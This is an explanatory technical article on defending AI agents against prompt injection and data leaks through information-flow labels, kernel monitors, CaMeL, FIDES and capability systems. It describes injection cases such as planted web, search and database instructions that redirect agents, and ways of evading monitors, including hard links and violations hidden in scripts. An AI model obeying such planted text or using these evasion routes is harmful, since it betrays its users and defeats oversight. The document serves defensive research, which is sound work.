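2. The tracing tool `strace` lists the system calls, or requests to the kernel, that the command and its child processes make. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates these into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload.
4. It checks the actions against the owner's policy and updates the labels.
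5. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

Network requests are harder to undo than file changes. The proxy forwards a request once the policy has allowed every action up to that point, so Tether can't take the request back if it later blocks another action in the same command.

Tether keeps a label *T* for the agent's context, meaning everything the agent has seen, and a label *L* for the contents of each file. Its main update rules are:

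```
read r             T     becomes  T ⊔ L(r)
write r            L(r)  becomes  L(r) ⊔ T
copy s to d        L(d)  becomes  L(s) ⊔ F(d)
join s1, s2 in d   L(d)  becomes  L(s1) ⊔ L(s2) ⊔ F(d)
```

*F(d)* is the label of the folder containing *d*. Reading a file raises the agent's label, and anything the agent then writes from its context inherits that label. Copying does not change *T*, because the contents pass from one file to another without entering the agent's context. An agent can therefore move secret files and still do public work afterwards. A copy also replaces the destination's old label, since the old contents are gone. If a command appends to a file instead, Tether joins the labels of the old and new contents.

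Tether also tracks data through pipes. When a stage reads a file, Tether adds that file to the process's list of sources and passes the list to every process downstream. If the agent runs `tail`, `cut` and `sort` on the error log and saves the result, the new file gets the log's label, even though `cut` has removed the dates and connection numbers. If `sort` prints the result to the agent instead, Tether treats this as the agent reading the log.

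### The same upload, allowed and then refused

Sistla and colleagues illustrate the rules with a company inventory, `servers.csv`, which the agent may read but not send outside. The agent may upload a harmless status report, `report.txt`, to GitHub. The policy allows only public files to be uploaded.

| What the agent runs | Abstract action | Label on `report.txt` | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `curl` sends `report.txt` to GitHub | upload | public | allowed |
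| `cp` copies `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | copy | public, then sensitive | allowed |
| `curl` sends `report.txt` to GitHub | upload | sensitive | refused |

The first and third commands are identical, so a monitor that checked only their text would have to allow both or refuse both. Tether can distinguish them because the copy changed the label on the report. The result would be the same if the agent first copied the inventory to a temporary file, since each copy would carry the label. A different report copied from a public template would remain public, and the agent could still upload it.

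Some other monitors search a log of past events instead of storing a label for each file. Sistla and colleagues show why this gets difficult, using Amazon's rule language Dogwood. A rule for one copy misses a chain of two, so the owner has to write another rule for each length. With *m* commands that can copy data and chains of up to *k* copies, the number of patterns is:

```
m + m² + ... + mᵏ
```

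With four such commands, covering every chain of up to three copies takes 84 patterns, and a chain of four copies evades them all. The owner could instead forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory, but that would also block the report copied from the public template.

Tether's policy and label rules are written in Lean, the language of a proof checker. The researchers proved seven properties of their test policy for action sequences of any length. For example, if the agent starts without secret data, no allowed sequence can bring any into its context. These proofs cover the abstract actions, but the translation from system calls to those actions is ordinary software that could miss something. The researchers therefore tested it with randomly generated workflows and an agent told to get past the monitor. In the first version, 40% of that agent's attacks succeeded,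 partly because Tether did not track hard links, which are extra names for the same file. After two rounds of fixes, none of the attacks succeeded.

### Tether's results and what the test left out

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sequences of agent actions, called trajectories, from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest contains system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena contains software work on simulated production systems. In the adversarial trajectories, the agent also pursued a harmful side task.

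In the main test, Tether stopped all 344 adversarial trajectories, 199 from MonitoringBenchHonest and 145 from LinuxArena. It also blocked 5 of the 218 benign trajectories from MonitoringBenchHonest and 69 of the 1,372 from LinuxArena. The comparison was Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, run both with its normal rules and with Tether's policy added. All figures in the table are percentages.

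| Monitor | Attacks stopped, MonitoringBenchHonest | False positives, MonitoringBenchHonest | Attacks stopped, LinuxArena | False positives, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100 | 2.3 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Auto mode | 86.9 | 35.3 | 97.9 | 5.7 |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 82.4 | 14.7 | 98.6 | 1.7 |

Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, whose effects don't appear in the command. Its verdicts could also change between runs. However, the comparison favours Tether because it covers only trajectories whose actions Tether can trace. A model that evaluates the meaning of an action can also assess cases that Tether can't.

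Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 were unrequested edits to protected system files, and seven were contacts with undeclared outside hosts. Sistla and colleagues reasonably argue that a monitor should flag both. The other 17 came from commands such as a recursive `grep`, which opens every file in a folder and its subfolders. Tether counted any secret file among them as read by the agent, even if `grep` printed nothing from it.

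The 100% figure applies only to in-scope attacks, in which every action ran in the foreground and Tether had a model of what each action did. The researchers separately examined other trajectories they could replay. They judged 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest trajectories and 22.1% of LinuxArena trajectories to be beyond any monitor of this type, because judging them requires understanding the content. For instance, if an agent is allowed to edit a program, a monitor can't tell from system calls whether the new code is malicious. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases. Tether can detect these and block them or ask the user, but it can't yet follow data through them. For example, it could stop an agent from scheduling a cron job but couldn't track what the job did later.

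The false-positive rates may be somewhat optimistic too. The researchers used a model to refine the policy over several rounds, testing it on benchmark trajectories until it no longer blocked too much harmless work. New tasks could produce more false alarms. Sistla and colleagues also point out that real attacks are rare, so most blocks will be mistakes. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, the combined false-positive rate of 4.7% would produce about 47 false alarms for every real attack.

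In the web shop, the administrator could label the error log as untrusted and the server's settings as protected. Under the researchers' test policy, the agent could no longer edit the settings after reading the log, even if a visitor had persuaded it to try or the edit was a genuine repair. The label applies to the whole log file, so Tether can't separate a visitor's words from the server's own.

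By default, Tether treats the agent's context as clean at the start, but in the nightly script, cron's shell pipes the log into the agent's first prompt. The administrator would therefore also have to mark the context as untrusted from the outset, unless Tether monitored that pipeline too.

### ActPlane's rules in the kernel

For *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) first collected 84 instruction files that 64 popular software projects give their agents, and split them into 2,116 statements. About 64% were policies, which tell the agent what to do or avoid, and the rest were descriptions.

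Of the policies, 83% concerned something a computer could observe, such as a command or the contents of a file, and the other 17% concerned matters such as tone or reasoning. A monitor could check 29% from a single event, such as a push to the main branch. A further 16% depended on several events. To enforce "run tests before committing", for example, a monitor has to track whether the tests passed after the latest edit. At least one policy that depended on several events appeared in 81% of the projects.

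ActPlane enforces rules inside the Linux kernel, and a rule can cover one event or several. Like Tether, it attaches labels to processes, files and network connections. A process that reads a file of passwords gets that file's label, and so do the programs it starts and the files it writes. If any of these processes then tries to contact an outside server, a rule can block the connection. ActPlane stores each set of labels as 64 bits, so it can join two sets with a bitwise OR.

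ActPlane has no disposable copy. A "block" rule stops an operation before it happens, but a "kill" rule ends the process only afterwards, when a file may already have been deleted. A "notify" rule just sends the agent a message. ActPlane lets the agent add rules for itself because it can often identify which command a phrase like "the tests" refers to. It can't weaken the rules its owner loaded before the agent started.

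Labels in ActPlane never disappear by themselves. When too many accumulate, Zheng and colleagues suggest continuing in a new subprocess that starts without them. Whoever wrote a rule can also clear its labels, but an agent can't clear safety labels it inherited from its owner.

### What a check on tool calls misses

Many agent monitors inspect only the model's tool calls, such as the text of a shell command. To test what this misses, Zheng and colleagues used 38 rules from the projects they had studied. For each rule, an agent wrote two sequences that complied and three that broke it. One violation was a direct command, one was inside a script, and one was hidden in another file that a harmless-looking command would run.

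ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations. The other systems (a model reviewing each call, a set of text patterns and a label system for tool calls) detected between 34% and 40%. They did about as well as ActPlane on direct commands but caught almost none of the hidden violations. In the kernel, a commit looks the same whether the agent typed the command or ran a script it wrote earlier.

After a refusal, the agent corrected itself in 97.7% of the detected cases when ActPlane explained which rule the agent had broken, compared with 31.4% when the agent received only a generic error. Overall, ActPlane produced the right outcome in 75.8% of the 190 sequences, compared with 45% to 49% for the three systems that checked tool calls.

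ActPlane still wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sequences, nearly always because the model that translated the rules made them too broad. In a separate safety test with 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. Its kernel checks could not observe some of the remaining failures, such as harmful messages and changes inside a remote service.

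ActPlane added little overhead. With 32 rules loaded, it increased the running time of replayed agent work by 1.9% and of a Linux kernel build by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the overhead was as high as 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements, so they include the overhead of monitoring but not of intervening. Tracing with `strace` slowed Tether's experiments, and Sistla and colleagues suggest that future work could use a faster tracing method.

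### When the compiler repeats what it has read

Both systems can track which files a program has opened, but sometimes the owner wants one program to read a file and another not to. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes this problem in a project that simulates fluid flow. Some source files contain unpublished or licensed scientific models. The compiler has to read them to build the program, but the coding agent must not, because whatever it reads goes to an outside model provider.

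The agent starts the compiler, and both run under the same user account. Roy listed 15 ways the protected text could reach the agent and compared them with the permission rules and sandbox of Claude Code. Both protections covered two routes, the sandbox alone covered seven, and the permission rules alone covered one. Neither covered the other five. Roy worked out most of these results from the documentation and saw only two routes refused in practice, so the numbers describe one setup and don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

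The compiler was one of the five uncovered routes. It has to read the files, and its output goes back to the agent. An error message may quote the line that caused it, and some compiler settings print much more. The finished program also contains numerical constants from the protected models.

Roy considered whether ActPlane could solve this. Under its normal rules, the compiler would inherit the agent's label, so a rule that kept the agent from the files would also stop the build. The owner could make an exception for the compiler, but then the agent could run the compiler and read its output.

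Tether would at least detect the flow. If the compiler had read a protected file and then printed anything, Tether would treat this as the agent reading the file, even if the compiler printed only "build complete". The owner would have to refuse the build or let the agent's context take on the file's label, and either way wouldn't learn how much of the file the output had revealed.

The owner needs to deliberately declassify some of the compiler's output, using a filter that passes only the parts the agent may see. Roy describes a separate account that runs a fixed build and returns a filtered answer. Returning only "passed" or "failed" leaks very little, but the agent can't see what to fix. Including the error message lets the agent work properly but may reveal a protected line. Roy accepts that leak in the current setup and has not closed the compiler route.

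Like the fake error reports in Sentry, a compiler error that quotes an outside contributor's code would give the agent a stranger's words in a message from a trusted tool.

### What provenance recorders capture of a pipe

A less ambitious approach is to record what happened and leave the decisions to a person who investigates later. *ProvMark* (Chan, Pasquier and colleagues, 2019) compared SPADE, OPUS and CamFlow, three Linux tools that build such records. It ran small programs with and without a particular system call and checked whether the call appeared in each tool's record.

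Only OPUS recorded the creation of a pipe, and only CamFlow recorded the `tee` system call, which duplicates data from one pipe into another. SPADE and CamFlow recorded file reads and writes, but OPUS did not by default. An investigator who relied on only one of these tools could therefore have missed a link between two stages.

These results come from the default settings of 2019 versions, so they don't show what current versions record. Chan and colleagues tested single system calls and excluded programs that run at the same time, as the stages of a pipeline normally do. They also found that the tools represented even a simple file renaming quite differently from one another, which makes it harder to tell whether a gap in a record means nothing happened.

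Even a complete record of the nightly job's system calls couldn't show which log line led the agent to restart the server, because that choice happened inside the model.

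## Can provenance be tracked through a language model?

Since the operating system can't determine which of a model's inputs influenced a command, it is safest to assume that all of them did. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) applies this assumption inside the agent by giving anything a model writes the join of the labels on everything it has read. In the nightly job, a visitor's words in one log line would make the report and every later command untrusted, even if the server wrote the other 199 lines.

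Developers can make labels more useful by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. They can also let the agent run normally and estimate which text affected what it did.

### Three kinds of influence

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents a program called NeuroTaint. It searches the log of a finished run for paths from a source, where untrusted or secret data enters, to a sink, an operation where that data could do harm. The paper distinguishes three kinds of influence and illustrates each with a simulated attack on real agent software.

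In the simplest kind of flow, content from the source reaches the sink, perhaps in different words. For example, a research agent reads a web page with a hidden request to paraphrase a confidential patient note in its memo. The memo then describes the patient's illness and treatment without quoting the page, so a search for copied sentences finds nothing.

Text can also change which tool the agent uses. In the second example, an agent normally runs some code after a web search, but a planted search result leads it to send its findings to an outside address instead. This example still involves some copying, because the address from the search result appears in the tool call. If a page led an agent to delete a file, the tool call might contain none of the page's words.

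Finally, stored data can influence a later session. An agent might save a confidential revenue forecast, then retrieve the note three days later and put the figure in a report. The save and the retrieval are both ordinary operations in separate sessions, much like Monday's note and Tuesday's repair in the web shop.

None of this shows whether the text was a good reason for the action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent provenance, points out that a false note in memory can cause an action without supporting it. When the nightly agent explains a restart in its report, the justification it gives may differ from what influenced the decision.

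### Willison's two models

A developer can keep the untrusted label off an agent's decisions by giving the reading to another model. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model, which receives the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them and stores results under names such as `$VAR1`. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email:

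1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`. The user sees the summary, but the privileged model never does.

A malicious email can spoil the summary, but it can't change what the privileged model does, because that model receives only the user's request and the names of the variables.

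Willison nevertheless called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. The protection fails if a single programming mistake passes untrusted text to the privileged model, or if a user pastes a stranger's text into the request.

The design also had a gap that Willison had not noticed. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps correctly, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. An attacker who can write in the notes may get the quarantined model to return a different address, and the document then goes to the wrong person even though the plan was correct.

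### A request traced through CaMeL

Google DeepMind researchers pointed out this gap in 2025 and designed CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before either model has read any untrusted text. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which others.

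If the user asks CaMeL to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting, the program looks roughly like this:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

The interpreter runs it line by line:

1. It fetches the email and records that the text came from the inbox, where a stranger could have written it.
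2. It gives the email to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The interpreter records that `address` depends on `email`, so it is untrusted too.
3. Before sending anything, it compares the origin and value of `address` with the owner's policy. If the address is on a list of trusted contacts, the message goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

The sender of the email can influence `address`, but can't add a second message or attach a file, because the program was complete before either model read the email. The body of the message stays trusted because it came from the user's request. A single label for the session would have made the body untrusted as well.

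The CaMeL paper calls these tags capabilities, but they work like taint labels that also record who may read each value. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies that use them. Willison, who welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence that didn't rely on more AI, was nervous about leaving that work to users.

### How FIDES hides untrusted results

CaMeL needs a complete plan at the start. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call, receives the result and then chooses the next. FIDES labels the conversation and each value, and checks the labels before each tool call.

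The basic integrity rule allows a tool call with serious consequences only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. An owner can relax this rule for particular arguments. For example, a message may contain a summary of an untrusted web page as long as the decision to send it and the recipient are trusted.

A second rule protects confidentiality by allowing the agent to send data only to people who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may receive a text derived from both.

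With the basic rule alone, a single untrusted email would block most useful actions for the rest of the run. FIDES therefore puts a tool result, or part of one, into a hidden variable whenever its label is more restrictive than the conversation's. The model still receives the trusted fields of an email, but only a variable name in place of the body. It can pass that name to another tool or have a quarantined model process the contents.

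If the model has to read a variable's contents, it can call a tool named `inspect`. The conversation then takes on the label of those contents. A policy can make an exception for a yes-or-no answer, which has little room for an injected instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. Without the policy checks, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against either, and the hidden variables let the agent complete more tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

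| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Part of FIDES's loss came from GPT-4o, which sometimes confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

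The finding of zero successful injections depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were certain to cover the attacks in the test. In practice, an owner has to choose labels without knowing where an attack will appear.

One banking task shows how this could go wrong. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction, and the agent changed it because a transaction was for a large amount, without reading the description. This broke no rule because the amount counted as trusted, even though the sender of a payment chooses its amount.

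FIDES also doesn't stop every leak of confidential data. Someone who can see which tools an agent calls may learn something about the confidential text that led to those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would more or less mean forbidding public actions after the agent has used any confidential data.

### The cost in finished work

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compared CaMeL, running more recent models, with their own system, Elba, on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. An Elba agent writes programs in Haskell, and Elba rejects a program before running it if the program could perform a type of action the owner has not allowed. Elba also tracks what the program reads, and reading untrusted data reduces the program's rights to those of the data's source. Unlike a CaMeL agent, an Elba agent can read something and then write its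 next program in response.

The table shows how many of the 21 tasks each system completed when not under attack. CaMeL still uses two separate models when its data-flow checks are off.

| Model | CaMeL, checks off | CaMeL, checks on | Elba, checks off | Elba, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
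| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

The ordinary GPT-4o agent in Costa and colleagues' test completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks, or between 19 and 20 of the 21. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but most of CaMeL's loss came from the checks rather than from splitting the work between two models. A stronger model can't complete a task if the policy forbids a step the task needs. Elba lost less, but took about three times as long to run.

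All four models resisted all 105 standard attacks under both systems even with the checks off, so tests with these attacks showed no benefit from the checks. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case in Elba. Whenever a sub-agent read text containing an attack, they replaced the sub-agent's whole prompt with that text, so that it received the attacker's instructions as its task.

Up to 42% of these injections succeeded without checks, depending on the model, and none of the 2,940 succeeded with them. The models completed 294 to 351 of 735 tasks with the checks on, compared with 494 to 558 with them off. This is a better test of a label system than a collection of known attacks, because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is.

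Elba can also guarantee where a value came from by never letting the model write it. Zhou and colleagues asked an agent to compile bibliographies and let it save only records that a function had fetched from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The agent could select and sort the records but couldn't alter them. None of its 925 citations had an invented author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

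CaMeL also did poorly in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), where the researchers wrote policies that required values such as a recipient or an amount to come from trusted fields. It completed 13.3% of tasks without an injection and 13.9% under attack. Since the two rates are almost the same, the attacks probably didn't cause the failures.

Zhou and colleagues cite Agent Origin Sets, a control used in Google's Chrome browser that restricts which websites an agent may read or change. This control is much coarser because it doesn't trace what the model does with the text it finds on those sites.

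### Tasks whose steps depend on the text

CaMeL's early results on AgentDojo looked much better. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that CaMeL allowed almost no successful attacks while still completing a high share of the tasks. They argue that the benchmark made this easy because, by their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. Costa and colleagues use a broader definition and classify about 20 of the tasks as dependent on data, most of them in the banking and Slack settings.

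Li and colleagues wrote 60 new tasks that require replanning. Each includes a useful third-party instruction, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first, so an agent that ignores every outside instruction can't complete the tasks. CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness, and Li and colleagues conclude that almost all existing defences are far from ready for real use.

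*AutoDojo* (2026) sorts tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text:

- In a fully specified task, the user supplies everything, such as the new address for an account.
- In a task with an open parameter, the user names the action but not all the details, for example by asking the agent to pay the bill in a certain file.
- In a task with an open action, the user asks the agent to do whatever a document requires, such as everything on an online to-do list.

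The defences were less effective when requests left more open. This is hard to avoid, because a user who asks an agent to follow a document has given the document's author some control over the agent. Labels can show that an instruction came from the document, but not whether the user would have approved of it.

The nightly job combines both extremes. For "Explain these errors", the log affects only what the model writes. "If a known repair applies, run it" doesn't specify the possible repairs, so the administrator would have to supply them. CaMeL could then write a program with one branch for each approved repair, and nothing in the log could add another branch.

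Zhou and colleagues make a reasonable case for using label checks even when they block a lot of legitimate work. If the checks never allow an action that breaks the policy, a person needs to review only the actions they refuse. This saves work if most of a job's actions pass, but an unattended run has nobody to review the refused ones.

### Wrong answers inside a correct plan

Even when a plan is safe, untrusted text can affect its results. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that instructs the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The agent then sends the empty summary to the right person, as planned.

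AgentDojo originally recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on, but the researchers excluded them after a manual review. One reason they give for such exclusions is that some attacks only changed a text, without altering the agent's actions or leaking anything confidential. Excluding such attacks makes sense for a system that controls actions, but the absence of successful attacks doesn't mean that the answers were correct.

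In the web shop, a visitor who had broken in could try to make the quarantined model describe the errors as routine. FIDES would correctly label the report untrusted. The administrator could require every value in the report to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't write about the log.

The same applies to a plan with approved repairs. A visitor could make the quarantined model report that a restart was necessary, and the program would take that branch. The harm would be limited to an unnecessary restart, perhaps every night.

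### When one protected agent instructs another

Willison warned in 2023 against feeding one model's output into another, because the first model may pass on an injected instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even when CaMeL protects every agent in the chain.

The system has three agents. One reads a database, another sends messages by email or the chat service Slack, and the third, an orchestrator, instructs both. The user asks the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the database.

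1. The database agent returns the records. Its planning model never reads them, so its plan doesn't change.
2. The orchestrator has a quarantined model summarise the records, and the planted instruction survives in the summary. The orchestrator's own plan doesn't change either.
3. The orchestrator inserts the summary into a sentence that asks the messaging agent to send it to Julie.
4. The messaging agent treats the whole sentence as its user's request. Its planning model reads the planted instruction and adds an email to the attacker.

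Each agent follows a plan based only on input it treats as trusted. The failure occurs between the second and third agents, where untrusted data becomes part of a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the orchestrator's instruction and the untrusted data through separate channels. The messaging agent's planning model receives only the instruction, and the summary arrives as a value with its labels attached. On a set of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Ordinary attacks therefore rarely succeeded against CaMeL in each agent, even without separate channels, although the database example shows that a suitable one can. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, but only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

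In a Unix pipeline, a script that inserts one agent's output into another's prompt does the same thing as the orchestrator. A pipe carries only text, so the second agent doesn't receive the labels that CaMeL kept inside the first.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

A less strict system could drop an input's label when that input probably had no effect on the answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method from earlier research that looks for a smaller set of inputs that produces a similar answer, then has the model write the answer again from those inputs alone. If the new answer is about as good, it can carry a less restrictive label, because the model wrote it without the other inputs. This requires extra model calls, though, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* warns that running a model several times may be too slow for some agents.

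*Sightline* (2026) instead predicts which inputs flow into a tool call. In tests with an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% when counted by episode. It kept the labels on almost all the calls that carried out an attack, and an integrity policy based on its predictions let none of those calls through.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones that show how much information an output contains about each source. A report might carry a strong label from one log line and a weak one from another. The owner would still have to decide how weak a label must be before the agent may ignore it, and an attacker might need only a few words to change a command.

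### Reconstructing influence after a run

NeuroTaint looks for influence once the agent has finished. It works in three stages:

1. It builds a graph of the run that connects each source to later tool calls. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it and restores them in later sessions.
2. For each sink, it searches the tool call for content from the connected sources. It looks first for a unique marker that it added to the source text, then for overlapping words, and then for similar meaning. It also compares the call with separate pieces of a long document, in case most of the document is irrelevant.
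3. If it finds no content, it asks another model whether the agent would have made the same call with neutral text in place of the source. If the answer is no, it reports that the source influenced the decision.

The third stage can detect a change of action even when no words were copied. However, the second model only predicts what the agent would have done, and it estimates its own confidence. It also reads the original history, so an attacker might be able to influence its verdict too.

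To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, a source influences a sink. In the other half, both may appear but the source has no real effect. NeuroTaint correctly flagged 187 scenarios, wrongly flagged 16 and missed 13, which gives these scores:

```
precision = 187 / (187 + 16) = 0.921
recall    = 187 / (187 + 13) = 0.935
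F1        = 2 × 0.921 × 0.935 / (0.921 + 0.935) = 0.928
```

FIDES, which they used for comparison, had an F1 score of 0.522. The table shows how many scenarios each system flagged.

| Type of scenario | Total | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content reached the sink within one session | 130 | 122 | 86 |
| Source changed the agent's action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Influence crossed sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
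| No real influence | 200 | 16 | 106 |

The comparison favours NeuroTaint because the two systems serve different purposes. FIDES has to allow or refuse a call before it happens, so it is designed to refuse whenever untrusted text might have influenced the call. TaintBench counts each such refusal as an error if the text turns out to have had no effect. NeuroTaint can examine the finished run and use another model to do so. Because the run is already over, a false alarm doesn't stop any work, but NeuroTaint can't stop an attack either.

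FIDES has a lower F1 score on TaintBench than a detector that flagged every scenario, which would score 0.667, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. FIDES's misses also need explaining, because under Costa and colleagues' rule, an agent that had read a planted search result would carry the untrusted label into its next tool call, even if it copied none of the words.

The version in this test relied mainly on known paths between tools. It flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. This suggests that the test didn't fully reproduce the original system. FIDES's poor result across sessions is more convincing, because labels that exist only during a run can't connect Monday's note to Tuesday's repair.

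Cai and colleagues defined the three kinds of influence, built the detector and wrote the test, so it isn't surprising that these fit together. As precautions, two of them independently reviewed every scenario template, and the team fixed the correct answers before comparing the systems. On two older benchmarks, which measure unsafe actions instead of influence, NeuroTaint and FIDES had almost identical scores. Independent confirmation may take a while, since Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that covers the whole chain of provenance.

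False alarms may be a bigger problem in practice than in these tests, which produced 16. Fourteen came from scenarios where the output was about the same subject as the source but did not depend on it, and NeuroTaint wrongly flagged every such scenario. The nightly report is always about the same subject as the log. Cai and colleagues also used a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60, for what they call safe-control policies. If this refers to the harmless scenarios, the stricter threshold would have reduced false alarms in the tests, but it couldn't be applied the same way to real runs because nobody knows in advance which ones are harmless.

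NeuroTaint would still be useful for the web shop. Its audit averaged only 0.25 seconds per unit of the agent's work, so the administrator could run it after every nightly job. But the script merges identical lines and pipes all 200 into the prompt together, so NeuroTaint could probably trace a restart only to the log as a whole. To learn which line was responsible, the administrator would have to give the agent each line as a separate source, with its date and the visitor's address still attached.

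## Does limiting each stage's authority solve the problem?

The web shop's administrator can limit what the agent can do, even if they can't tell which log line influenced it. An agent with no right to restart the server can't restart it, whatever a visitor writes. Under the principle of least authority, each program gets only the rights its task needs. How a program receives those rights also matters, as an incident from the 1970s shows.

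### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

Hardy recounts the incident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics about its use, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let the debugging output replace the billing records.

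The compiler used its own permission to write to a file that the user had named. Hardy called it a confused deputy because it "serves two masters" and had no way to specify whose authority it was using when it opened a file.

The obvious fixes didn't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare's programmers then added a way for the compiler to choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two.

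Hardy's remedy was to use capabilities, each of which would identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it, and the compiler would never need to handle a file name.

### How a shell passes on an open file

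Unix has had part of this remedy all along. Suppose Tymshare's compiler were a Unix program called `fort` that always ran with the rights of the SYSX account. A user could specify the debugging file in two ways:

```
fort prog.f --debug /sysx/bill     # the compiler opens the file with its own rights
fort prog.f 3> /sysx/bill          # the user's shell tries to open the file, and fails
```

The first command repeats the accident. In the second, `3>` makes the shell open the file before it starts the compiler. The shell runs with the user's rights, so the kernel refuses to open the file. If the user had named a file of their own, the shell would have passed it to the compiler as file descriptor 3. A file descriptor is the number a program uses to refer to an open file. Standard input, output and error are 0, 1 and 2.

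In the nightly job, `tail` receives the path of the error log and opens it with the rights of `deploy`. The agent's input pipe and its output file, set by `> report.md`, are already open when it starts, so it can explain the errors without the right to open any of the shop's files.

Redirection gives a program an open file without taking away its ambient authority, so the agent can still open anything that `deploy` can. Even a read-only file descriptor may let a program change the file's permissions.

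### Capsicum

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added the missing parts to FreeBSD, a Unix-like system. Once a program enters "capability mode", neither it nor any program it starts can open a file by its path, contact a network address or leave the mode. The program can still use the files and connections it already has open.

Capsicum can also wrap a file descriptor in a capability with a list of permitted operations, chosen from about 60. A program may derive a weaker capability from one it holds, but not a stronger one. If it holds a capability for the folder `/lib`, it can open files inside that folder, but trying to open `../etc/passwd` fails because that path leads outside the folder.

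This suits programs that open everything they need and then process data in a loop, as most stages of a pipeline do. The network monitor `tcpdump`, which had a history of security flaws, needed only two extra lines to enter capability mode before reading any network traffic. The compression program `gzip` needed 409 lines, about 16% of its original size, and took 2.4 milliseconds longer per run. Watson and colleagues also began to explore a shell that would put each stage in a sandbox without changing the program.

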